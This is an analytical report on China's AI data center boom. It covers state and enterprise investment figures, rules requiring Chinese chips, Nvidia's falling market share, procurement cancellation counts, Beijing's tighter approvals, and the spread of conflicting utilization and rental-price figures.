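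The NDRC publicly emphasized state money less than Bloomberg's sources did. Its June statement on the decisive role of market forces came nine days after Bloomberg's report. On July 31, agency spokesperson Jiang Yi cited an expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang said this investment would come mainly from enterprises. The figure is an estimate by unnamed institutions, according to Liu's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), so it is not a budget either.

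The two accounts may be compatible. China Mobile and China Telecom are enterprises, so a data center they build with state funds could count as enterprise investment. If both figures are right and cover the same kinds of facilities, public plans would account for about half of the 4 trillion yuan. But the 2 trillion yuan plan and its 80% share come from unnamed sources, and the NDRC confirmed neither figure in its June and July briefings.

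Spending reports for 2026 support the emphasis on enterprises. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in its computing network in the first half of the year, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), while Tencent's capital spending reached 52.78 billion yuan in the second quarter, mainly for data centers and GPU clusters. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan from July to September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. At those rates, Tencent and Alibaba would together spend about 413 billion yuan a year, roughly half the 800 billion that the NDRC's figure implies. Some of the two companies' spending pays for other equipment and for sites abroad.

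Local governments are also moving quickly. In August, Inner Mongolia alone signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, more than two and a half times Tencent's second-quarter spending. Signed agreements are only promises, though, and the NDRC seems wary of them. Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reports that Jiang warned against a headlong rush to build at the July briefing and called for matching supply to demand. On a visit to Inner Mongolia in October, President Xi Jinping cautioned against disorderly expansion.

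### From local quotas to import restrictions

Chinese officials began with targets and advice. Shanghai's plan for 2024 and 2025 set a goal that more than half of the chips in new intelligent computing centers be Chinese. Elsewhere, many of the centers that local governments started in 2025 came with implicit directives to "buy Chinese", according to Reuters' *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*.

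National regulators had meanwhile started pressing private companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips. The Russian technology site CNews traces this to at least 2024, when officials made the request informally. In August 2025, MIIT wanted Alibaba, ByteDance and others to explain why they had chosen Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, over Chinese products. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia accelerators, including those they had already ordered. A crackdown on imports followed in October.

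The rule for state-funded data centers emerged in November 2025, when Reuters reported it from two unnamed people. New centers that receive state money may use only Chinese accelerators. The treatment of existing projects depends on how far construction has advanced:

- If a project is less than 30% complete, its sponsor must remove any foreign chips or cancel the orders for them. CNews adds that a sponsor who cannot replace the chips has to abandon the project.
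- If a project is further along, officials decide case by case.

At least one project stopped before breaking ground. It was in a northwestern province, and its sponsor had planned to use Nvidia chips.

The 30% threshold probably affected orders more than installed hardware. Builders normally install accelerators near the end, after the power and cooling are ready. Since everything except servers and networking takes about a third of the budget, a sponsor who has spent less than 30% has usually not begun spending on servers. A campus built in phases could be an exception, because one hall can be running while most of the site is unbuilt. Thubron and CNews do not explain how officials measure completion.

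The rule's scope is also uncertain. Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and the government had not published it. The rule covers most of the industry if any amount of state money counts, but if only direct grants count, many centers with bank loans or cheap land could be exempt.

In 2026 China extended the restrictions to imports, requiring companies to seek approval before importing Nvidia chips, even those that complied with US export controls, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. In May it banned imports of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor, which did not name the models. The same month, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which opened the way for their use in more sensitive sectors.

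Published policy can be much milder. Guangdong province's computing plan of November 26, 2026, reproduced by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, only "encourages" data centers to give priority to Chinese chips. The provincial government also admits that there is a generational gap in single-chip performance between Chinese chips and the best foreign ones. Guangdong contains one of the eight hubs, so a binding national ban would normally shape its plan. The province may be relying on unpublished instructions or may have kept some room to choose.

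### What buyers' records show

Purchasing records provide a check on the rules because they list what developers say they will buy. In a review published in November 2026, Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It used similar records in July 2025 to count canceled projects. The new review found projects and equipment agreements worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

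The total includes buildings and power systems, and it combines finished installations with signed contracts and plans that may never go ahead, so it does not measure spending on Nvidia chips. The five largest projects that Baptista describes were still at an early stage or under construction.

| Province | Value, billion yuan | Nvidia hardware | Latest stage that Baptista reports |
|---|---|---|---|
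| Fujian | 6.2 | H100 | Sponsor seeking commercial partners |
| Shaanxi | 3.0 | H100, H200 | State-owned contractor has won part of the work |
| Jilin | 2.26 | H100, alongside Chinese chips | Government prospectus |
| Inner Mongolia | 1.5 | 625 H200 servers | Work begun on two buildings |
| Gansu | 1.16 | About 3,072 H100 and H200 chips | Construction contract awarded |

These five projects come to 14.1 billion yuan, about 61% of the total. Baptista gives no evidence that any of them had received its chips. The largest, in Fujian, had not yet found its partners, so its sponsor had a reason to advertise the hardware that customers prefer.

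The projects would use few chips by national standards. A server of this type usually holds eight accelerator chips, so the Inner Mongolia project would have about 5,000, at a cost of 300,000 yuan each including the building. The same calculation for Gansu gives about 378,000 yuan per chip. At those rates, 23 billion yuan would pay for 61,000 to 77,000 chips if every project went ahead, about a tenth of what Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026. The true number is probably lower, because Jilin plans to use some Chinese chips and the Gansu contract may not cover the hardware.

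Some Nvidia clusters are running. The city government of Wuxi, Jiangsu, announced in March 2025 that a cluster with H800 chips had entered service. A venture of Damingcheng, a Shanghai-listed company, built another in Fujian, but a computing contract originally worth 759 million yuan ended early. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, and Washington restricted it only later, so the owners could have bought these chips legally and before Beijing's November 2025 rule.

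The Jilin and Gansu projects are harder to reconcile with that rule. The Jilin prospectus dates from April 2026 and the Gansu contract from July, months after officials were supposed to have barred foreign accelerators from new state-funded centers. A subsidiary of a state-owned construction group leads the Gansu consortium. That does not prove a violation, since a state-owned builder can work for a private client and a bank loan may not count as state funding. But developers still felt able to name Nvidia chips in documents that officials could read, so either the rule had gaps or local enforcement was weak.

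Universities were also buying Nvidia chips. Shenzhen University awarded a contract for three H100s in September 2026, and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US blacklist, bought two H200s in October. These purchases add almost nothing to national computing power, but they suggest that researchers at public institutions still want Nvidia hardware enough to seek it out, despite facing the same official preference for Chinese products.

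### Nvidia's share of chip shipments

The market research firm IDC counts the accelerators that sellers ship in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and Baptista and Pan give those for the first half of 2026.

| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total accelerators shipped | About 4 million | 2.008 million |
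| Nvidia | About 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | About 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from the first half of 2025, a loss of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by fewer than 272,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, enough to offset Nvidia's loss and raise the total slightly. Unit counts don't measure computing power, however, and one top Nvidia chip can do the work of several weaker ones.

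IDC's 34% share appears to contradict Nvidia's own statements, but IDC counts chips that reach the Chinese market, while Nvidia was describing its ability to compete and sell there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero, and in August 2026 Nvidia described itself as effectively excluded from China's data center market. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled B200 and B300 chips. Its figures also don't show how the projects in Reuters' review would get their hardware.

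Both governments pushed Nvidia's share down, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall Beijing's rules caused. IDC links the drop in GPU shipments to the limited supply of chips that Nvidia could legally sell. Beijing's effect is clearer for the H200. Washington began considering export licenses for it individually in January 2026, yet Bloomberg found in June that shipments had not started, and interpreted the delay as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. During those months, at least, Chinese policy was probably holding back purchases that US policy might have allowed. By November, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping the H200.

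### A market for Chinese chips, and who uses them

Supporters of the rules can argue that guaranteed buyers help a young industry. Steady orders help a chipmaker pay for its next design and give software engineers a reason to adapt their programs to its products. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 147% from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Its net loss shrank by almost 96%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). But gross profit rose more slowly than revenue, which implies that the gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%.

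Some of the demand looks real. IDC found that government agencies, internet companies and telecom carriers were adopting accelerators other than GPUs, a market in which four Chinese suppliers have a 95% share. Alibaba designs chips and also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it bears the cost if its chips do not work. Jiang said in July that 60,000 Chinese AI chips were running in Zhengzhou, at a core site of the national supercomputing network.

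The rules also protect against US restrictions. On November 19, 2026, Washington began requiring licenses for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. These centers provide about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, although ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth. Tencent and Alibaba both warned of disruption from the requirement, which would not have affected a center in Gansu full of Huawei chips.

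Some evidence suggests that customers still prefer Nvidia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese labs used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. If so, the labs must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. RAND reported in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware and that Chinese software was too immature to fully replace Nvidia's. The hardware has improved since then, but Guangdong's plan shows that officials still see a gap.

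Tencent's experience shows how a shortage and a surplus of computing can exist together. Its capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it could not buy enough GPUs, according to a China Securities Journal interview with Tencent executive Dowson Tong. Tong said in June 2026 that computing was still short. Chinese chips were also in limited supply, so this does not prove that Tencent rejected them. But a company that needs computing may not want what a distant city has installed, especially if its engineers must first rewrite their software.

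The case for the rules is strongest when the buyer of the chips also uses them, as Alibaba does, and weakest when a local developer chooses chips to qualify for funding and then has to find tenants. Both purchases add equally to a chipmaker's revenue and IDC's count, even though the developer buys before it has users. RAND makes a related criticism, calling Beijing's allocation of AI chips inefficient because state support can send scarce hardware to companies that use it poorly. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's assessment that Huawei would gain most if the draft plan's 80% share became binding. The state companies running the centers would still have to find enough users to fill them.

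## Procurement notices: the count of canceled Chinese projects

In July 2025 Reuters reported more than 100 cancellations of Chinese data center projects over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The significance of this sharp rise depends on how many projects there were, how large the canceled ones were and why their sponsors canceled them.

### What Reuters counted

Chinese public bodies publish notices when they invite bids, choose a contractor or call off a purchase, so outsiders can follow a project from its first tender. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for data centers, added up the state investment and counted the cancellations. The table combines Reuters' investment figures for 2024 (24.7 billion yuan) and 2025 up to July (12.4 billion yuan) because its count of cancellations covers roughly the same months.

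| | 2023 | 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State investment | Just over 2.4 billion yuan | 37.1 billion yuan |
| Cancellations | 11 | More than 100 |
| Cancellations per month | 0.9 | About 5.6 |
| Cancellations per billion yuan invested | 4.6 | About 2.7 |

State investment grew tenfold in 2024 and continued at close to that pace in 2025. Most of the 2025 money went to Xinjiang, a far-western region outside the eight hubs. Local spending was therefore moving away from the hubs even as Beijing promoted them.

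The review covers only part of the industry. Its investment figures add up to 39.5 billion yuan, or about $5.5 billion, over roughly two and a half years, while Reuters later put state funding for Chinese data centers at more than $100 billion. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from support that involves no government tender, such as loans and cheap land. A private developer that drops a project may not publish a notice either, so the true number of cancellations is probably higher.

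### Spending and cancellations rose together

State investment in data centers rose along with cancellations, which suggests that local governments were not abandoning data centers altogether. Some sponsors were canceling projects while others, or the same ones, were signing new contracts.

More projects will produce more cancellations even if each project is as likely to survive as before. If sponsors started 50 projects one year and 500 the next, and always canceled one in five a year after it started, annual cancellations would rise from 10 to 100. Reuters' figures fit this pattern, since investment grew faster than cancellations.

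The risk of cancellation did not necessarily fall. If the average project was much larger in 2024 than in 2023, the number of projects grew less than spending did, and the share canceled could have risen. Cancellations also lag behind investment, so some projects funded in 2024 may have failed after the review ended.

Reuters interprets the rise as a sign that local governments were growing more worried about returns. Its other reporting supports this, including estimates from four people that the centers were lightly used. But the count alone would have risen similarly if officials had remained confident and started many more projects.

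### From a count to a rate

Turning the count into a cancellation rate requires a total number of projects, and the available totals cover different things. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites figures from the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily. China had nearly 150 intelligent computing centers in operation in late 2024, and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. The sum, about 550, is consistent with the often-cited figure of over 500 announced projects.

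Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025) gives a higher number of finished centers, over 200 by April 2025, most of them small. Some of the additional centers may have opened during the winter, but the two sources may also define an AI data center differently. Chen Yili of CAICT said in June 2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers. A total that large must include many ordinary data centers.

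The rates below treat "more than 100" as exactly 100.

| Total used | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed centers of all kinds | 100 ÷ 7,000 | 1.4% |
| AI centers operating, planned or under construction, plus the canceled projects | 100 ÷ 650 | 15% |
| AI centers operating, planned or under construction | 100 ÷ 550 | 18% |
| Announced projects | 100 ÷ 500 | 20% |

The estimated share of projects canceled ranges from about 1% to 20%, and it would be higher with a narrower total. For example, 100 cancellations would be 25% of the roughly 400 unfinished centers.

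None of these is a true cancellation rate. The 7,000 licensed centers include many that have been running for years and can no longer be canceled, so 1.4% greatly understates the risk to a new project. The 550 AI centers are a snapshot from the middle of the 18 months. That total probably excluded projects that sponsors had already canceled, and it still included those they canceled later. It also covers only AI centers, whereas Reuters counted "data centre-related projects", which could include ordinary data centers or separate contracts for one site. Some sponsors of announced projects never invite bids, so their projects can end without a cancellation notice.

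Calculating a proper cancellation rate would require following one group of projects over time. For example, a researcher could list every data center that local governments first put out to tender in 2023 and check three years later how many were running, unfinished or canceled. Researchers cannot reconstruct such a group from Reuters' review because Reuters published neither a list of projects nor its rules for counting a project as canceled.

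### What a cancellation notice leaves out

Even a proper rate would not measure how much computing China lost. Several facts about each project matter, and a count of notices leaves them out:

- The size of the project. If the 100 canceled projects were worth 10 million yuan each, they came to 1 billion yuan, a small fraction of the 37.1 billion that the state invested over the same months. At 700 million yuan each, they came to 70 billion, nearly twice what it invested.
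- The money already spent. A sponsor who cancels a plan before breaking ground loses little beyond design fees. One who cancels after finishing the building and the substation has already spent about a third of the full cost.
- Whether the sponsor tried again. Under China's Government Procurement Law, officials must void a tender that attracts fewer than three qualified bidders, or one in which every bid exceeds the budget. They normally have to hold a new one. A data center could therefore appear among the canceled tenders and still open a few months late.
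- The reason. A sponsor may have found no customers, failed to obtain chips, lost its financing or received an order from above.

The reason for the cancellations matters most for judging China's computing supply. Weak demand would point to overcapacity, while a lack of chips would point to a shortage. Lost financing or an order from above might mean that banks or officials had become better at rejecting bad projects.

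Two Chinese policies came too late to explain most of the cancellations. The NDRC's tighter scrutiny applied to projects planned after March 20, 2025, so it could have affected only about the last four months of the period. The rule against foreign chips in state-funded centers, which stopped at least one project, emerged only in November 2025. US export controls, however, were in force throughout the period, and Washington tightened them in October 2023, shortly before cancellations rose. A shortage of chips is therefore a plausible cause alongside weak demand, but the notices don't show how many cancellations were due to each.

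### Why local officials overbuilt

A computing center could bring a city assets and credit even without customers. But a project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments had expected the government and state-owned companies to buy the computing, and so had built without considering what the market needed. If every city expects other public bodies to be its customers, the country can end up with far more centers than those bodies can use.

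Urban investment companies, which local governments set up to borrow and build infrastructure, made it easier to act on that expectation. In the research note *算力风暴*, Wen and Wang (2025) say these companies moved into computing to support the regional economy and to find new kinds of business. A company that knows how to borrow and build can put up a data center quickly, but running a cluster and helping customers adapt their models take different skills. CAICT found in November 2025 that the load on AI computing centers varied widely. It singled out those led by local governments or state investment platforms as having room to deliver more value.

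National policy gave western officials another reason to build. When the NDRC launched EDWC, it said the program would narrow the regional gap because data moving west would bring capital, talent and industry with it. It also argued that electricity could make up 70% of a data center's operating costs, which seemed to give places with cheap power a large advantage. Irene and Nick object that operating costs are only a small part of the cost of AI computing. They cite a ChinaTalk estimate that electricity accounts for about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI data center over three years, since chips and construction cost so much more. By that estimate, halving the price of power would reduce a developer's total cost by only about 2.5%.

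Poor connections, idle chips or a shortage of technicians can easily erase a saving that small. A 2021 industry report that Irene and Nick cite found that 87.5% of China's data center workers were in the north, east and south. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that building in remote western provinces made no economic sense in the first place, because the lower operating costs came with worse performance and access. His claim is too broad, since some western centers were built for backup and other work that can wait, but it fits cities that hoped to attract AI developers.

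Chinese journalists have compared the boom with real estate. In February 2025 the magazine China Economic Weekly found that regions including Ningxia, Xinjiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had rushed to build AI computing parks, some assuming, as property developers had, that users would come once the buildings existed. The incentives are similar, since land, local borrowing and visible construction are central to both booms. But an accelerator loses much of its value within a few years as faster chips arrive, while an empty apartment can still be useful ten years later.

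China has built more wind and solar capacity than it can readily use, and Ma (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Beijing wants computing to absorb some of the excess. A western province could then justify a data center as a buyer for its power plants' electricity even if few customers wanted the computing. Ma also describes China as underinvesting in data centers relative to the United States, though the country could still have too many small local centers.

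### How Beijing tightened approvals

Beijing had earlier tried to slow construction with the 50% rack-up rule in its 2024 action plan, but the rule had large gaps. It applied only to cities that already had data centers in service for more than a year, so a city building its first center was exempt. It also left out smaller projects. Chinese planners usually call a data center large when it has at least 3,000 standard racks. A center with 1,000 H100 chips needs only about as much power as 500 standard racks, so a typical municipal AI center could avoid the rule.

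In spring 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers of every size. The financial news service Cailianshe reported the review on April 16, according to Trivium China. The next day the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told telecom carriers, cloud companies and data center owners in the city to submit their figures by April 22. The order came from the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration.

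Shanghai's survey covered finished, unfinished and planned facilities as they stood at midnight on March 31. Companies had to report their investment, construction status, computing power, rack-up rate, energy data, number of chips and the share of those chips that were Chinese. They were responsible for the accuracy of their answers and normally could not revise them.

With answers from every province, the NDRC could have calculated much better totals than any outsider. But Shanghai forbade companies to disclose the survey data to anyone, and the categories Shanghai named did not include canceled projects. So even if all the data had been published, the number of cancellations might have remained unknown.

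The assessment led to stricter rules within months. According to Reuters, the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also wanted to screen out weak proposals by requiring an agreement to purchase the computing power and a minimum utilization ratio. One unnamed person told Reuters about these two requirements but did not give the thresholds.

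The cutoff date limited the immediate effect. Nearly 400 AI centers were already planned or under construction in late 2024, and their sponsors presumably faced the new scrutiny only if they changed their plans. Many of the centers that opened over the next year or two would have begun under the looser rules.

A purchase agreement requires a sponsor to find a customer before building, whereas many cities had built first. The agreement is weaker evidence of demand when the customer belongs to the same government, because a city-owned cloud company could agree to rent half of a city-owned data center without having any outside users. To prevent this, officials would need to check who the buyer is and whether it has a use for the computing.

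The utilization test is hard to apply to a proposed center, which has no utilization yet. Officials could look at existing centers nearby, as the 2024 plan does, or accept the sponsor's forecast, which the sponsor has an incentive to inflate. They would also need to choose a measure, because a center's rack-up rate could meet a 50% threshold while its effective utilization falls below it.

By November 2025 the NDRC was publicly criticizing "small and scattered" facilities. China Energy News (2025) reported that policy would speed up the merger or closure of small, inefficient centers and require new large ones, in principle, to be built in the hub clusters. Under the 2024 plan, planners only had to give those clusters priority.

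The problem evidently continued into 2026. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumors that the NDRC and MIIT had circulated guidance on what kinds of data centers local governments could build. In September, The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) cited the research firm BloombergNEF as saying that large projects now needed national approval before construction. Beijing aimed to limit speculative and duplicate investment.

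A local government now needs Beijing's consent for a large project and, if the 2025 ban is still in force, cannot join a small one. These limits should prevent some waste, although officials in Beijing may be no better than a city at predicting demand for a technology that changes this quickly. They are also under pressure to approve projects. MIIT's five-year plan calls for intelligent computing to grow about sixfold between 2025 and 2030, to 9,800 EFLOPS, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026). Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee that advises the ministry, expects servers to be in short supply over that period but warned against duplicate investment and idle equipment.

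### What newer records add

The newest procurement figures count awarded contracts rather than canceled projects. Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*, reports at least 158 winning bids above 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. They totaled more than 113 billion yuan, an average of about 715 million yuan per bid.

That is nine times the state investment that Reuters found for about the same part of 2025, but the two totals are not comparable. Telecom carriers accounted for more than half of the large tenders in Wu's figures, and Reuters' review of government purchasing may have mostly left them out. The 2026 total also excludes contracts below 100 million yuan, so it probably misses many of the small local projects that worried the NDRC. The total does show that tighter approvals had not stopped construction.

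Wu puts investment in intelligent computing infrastructure at 728.8 billion yuan for the first three quarters of 2026, but only 13.6% of the projects were operating. Another 71.6% were in planning or preparation, and the remaining 15% or so were presumably under construction. In Inner Mongolia, operating projects made up 7.46% of planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026).

Low shares like these are normal in a fast-growing pipeline, because new plans accumulate faster than anyone can build. They are not evidence that the remaining projects will fail, but they do mean that sponsors could still cancel a large part of the pipeline before buying any chips, and that announced investment is a poor guide to how much computing capacity China will have.

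*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties still competing for data centers in July 2026, sometimes ahead of major cities. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park, four times the state investment that Reuters found for the whole country in 2024. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center with 15,000 petaflops of computing power, equal to about 15,000 H100s if officials measured it at 16-bit precision.

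Both projects are too large to be covered by a ban on small ones. If the ban leads local officials to propose larger centers, it could reduce the number of failures while raising the cost of each. Smaller facilities were also still opening, and Wu mentions new ones in Tuoli (Xinjiang) and Guangnan (Yunnan). Their sponsors may have planned them before the ban, or may be companies it does not cover.

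National approval could also make failed projects harder to count. If officials in Beijing reject a project before its sponsor invites bids, no procurement notice will record the decision. The number of canceled tenders could then fall even as officials stop more projects.

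## Site reports, utilization figures and rental prices: how much Chinese capacity stands idle

Procurement notices end when a contractor gets the job, so they don't show whether a finished data center has customers. Reporters have to ask the people who build and run the centers. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, Caiwei Chen's March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers.

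The interviewees said most of the companies running the new centers were struggling to stay in business. Xiao Li, a former real estate contractor who moved into data centers in 2023, knew of two projects that were having trouble raising more money because investors expected poor returns. Their managers were selling surplus GPUs, but few people were buying. Some owners preferred to leave a center empty, because the income from renting out a small part of it would not cover electricity and maintenance.

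Chen's report is good evidence that some centers were in trouble and of how they got there, but weaker evidence of how many were, because the interviewees described the projects they happened to know.

### What lower rents do to a data center

Most of the new centers planned to make money by renting GPUs to companies that train models. According to Chen, the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

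The cost of the H200 project in Inner Mongolia gives a rough idea of what that fall meant for owners. The project would cost about 300,000 yuan per chip, including the building, or 2.4 million yuan for eight chips. The table uses the same 2.4 million yuan for an eight-chip H100 server and ignores running costs.

| Monthly rent | Share of the time rented | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
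| 180,000 yuan | 100% | 1.1 |
| 75,000 yuan | 100% | 2.7 |
| 75,000 yuan | 30% | 8.9 |

An owner with steady tenants could still recover the cost at the lower rent, but one with tenants 30% of the time would need almost nine years, and by then the chips would be worth very little.

Fixed costs, such as staff, network lines and upkeep of the power and cooling systems, are a more likely reason than electricity for owners to leave a center empty. These costs stay the same however few servers are running. An eight-chip server and its share of the cooling draw about 14 kilowatts, which costs some 5,000 yuan a month at an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A tenant paying 75,000 yuan a month covers that about 15 times over.

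### Rents fell before DeepSeek R1

A common explanation for the slump is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a Sixth Tone commentary, blames R1 for much of the drop in demand and says the model matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost. Companies could adapt DeepSeek's free model instead of training their own.

The slump began before R1's release, so R1 cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, described the fall in rental prices to about 75,000 yuan ten months into 2024. In September 2024, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* summarized Chinese media investigations that found too much capacity, too little technical skill and inflated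 expectations of demand. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), published three days after R1's release, described lukewarm demand during 2024 and graphics cards that owners had never unpacked.

KrASIA puts rents in early 2024 at 120,000 to 180,000 yuan, so the drop was between 38% and 58%, depending on the starting rent. Rents for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that some companies use for AI, fell by about 40% over the same months.

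KrASIA gives these rents per card, which must be a mistake, because at 75,000 yuan a month a single H100 would pay for itself in about four months. Split among eight chips, as in Chen's report, the same rent comes to about $1.80 per chip per hour, close to what customers elsewhere were paying. H100 rents also fell outside China during 2024 as Nvidia's production caught up with its orders, so overbuilding was probably only part of the reason they fell in China.

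### How the 80% figure spread

The most widely repeated figure in Chen's report is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Chen attributed it to two Chinese outlets, 36Kr and Jiazi Guangnian, and did not explain how they had arrived at it. The figure is an upper limit and excludes capacity that was already running.

Later writers dropped these qualifications one at a time. The subheading of TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives the figure as 80% of new data center capacity, without "up to". Muhammad Zuhair, at the technology site Wccftech, applied it to all of China's AI computing resources. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026), a report on competition between the United States and China, extended it to "as many as 80 percent of China's data centers". The bank's only source for the figure was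 Chen's report.

JPMorganChase also changed the explanation, attributing the idle centers to China's limited ability to produce advanced AI server racks. Chen's interviewees said nearly the opposite, that owners had chips but could not find tenants. More chips would help fill the idle centers in JPMorganChase's account but would add to the surplus in Chen's.

The 80% idle figure is implausible for China's AI computing as a whole. Suppose the large cloud companies keep 60% of their chips busy. For 80% of the national total to be idle, everyone else would have to own two-thirds of the chips and use none of them.

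Local centers probably own far less than that. Trivium China counted over 200 finished AI centers in April 2025, most of them small. If they averaged 1,000 accelerators each, they would hold about 200,000. IDC estimates that sellers shipped about 4 million accelerators in China in 2025, 20 times as many. Even if the centers averaged 5,000 each, they would hold about 1 million, a quarter of that year's shipments. Local centers could therefore be almost entirely unused while most of China's AI chips were in use elsewhere.

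### Which utilization figures can be compared

Other figures for how much Chinese computing is in use range from under 5% to 63%, largely because they measure different things.

| Origin of the figure | What it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Liehong, National Data Administration, August 2024 | Data centers in the EDWC program | Racks with equipment installed | 63% |
| Science and Technology Daily | One western AI center | Racks with equipment installed | Under 50% |
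| Science and Technology Daily | The same center | Use of installed servers | Under 30% |
| Inspur's AI research institute | AI centers nationwide | Average use of computing power | About 30% |
| Reuters' sources, July 2025 | Some of the new centers | "Utilization", not defined | 20–30% |
| 36Kr and Jiazi Guangnian, cited by Chen | Newly built computing | Unused resources | Up to 80% |
| State Information Center, 2024 | Privately held servers | Load on ordinary processors | Under 5% |

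The western center had 1,000 accelerators, or room for that many, and stood more than 20 kilometers outside its city, where land and clean energy were cheap. It cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. Its rack-up rate was clearly lower than the 63% that Liu announced for the program, and below the 50% level at which officials are supposed to stop planning new large centers nearby.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimated average server utilization across China at about 30%, according to Huxiu. If the western center's figure measures the same thing, its installed servers were only a little less busy than average, and it stood out mainly for its empty racks.

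The official 63% and Inspur's 30% can both be right. If both applied to the same group of centers, the share of planned capacity in use would be

0.63 × 0.30 ≈ 19%.

A reporter could truthfully describe such centers as about 80% unused even though officials could count them as meeting the 60% rack-up target. There is no sign that 36Kr or Jiazi Guangnian calculated their 80% figures this way. The same calculation gives less than 15% for the western center.

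That helps explain the center's finances. If it had planned for 1,000 H100s, installed half of them and kept 30% of those rented at 75,000 yuan a month per eight chips, it would earn about 17 million yuan a year. That would cover a little over half of its operating costs and none of the cost of building it.

The estimate of 20–30% utilization from Reuters' sources, which implies 70–80% is unused, is fairly consistent with the 80% claim. It does not confirm a national figure, because the sources did not define utilization and were describing only some centers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, compares the same range with Beijing's goal of more than 60%. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall if the 20–30% measures how busy the machines are, because the official goal only requires racks to have equipment in them.

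The 5% figure covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, presumably machines that companies bought for their own use, and does not measure how busy AI accelerators are. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites it when discussing a glut of AI data centers, but it comes from a report on the public cloud by the NDRC-affiliated State Information Center.

Inspur's 30% average comes closest of these figures to measuring effective utilization, although it may count failed or repeated work as use. Huxiu does not describe Inspur's method or give a date. Nobody appears to have published a national figure that covers both the local centers and the clusters that large technology companies keep for themselves.

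### Shortage beside surplus in 2026

The market for good chips had tightened by 2026. Huxiu reported that high-end computing was scarce at Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, ByteDance, Huawei Cloud and the main AI clusters of the three state telecom carriers, while many new local centers still had little work. Zheng Zheng, the network company executive, told a conference in Shanghai in November that the industry's real problem was this combination of surplus and shortage.

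Xie Rendong, deputy general manager of Tencent Financial Cloud, told the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie also said that computing rental had risen 62% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Yicai Global. The 62% figure probably refers to the amount of computing rented, since Xie then predicted that rental would grow from 5% to 30% of total computing supply within three years.

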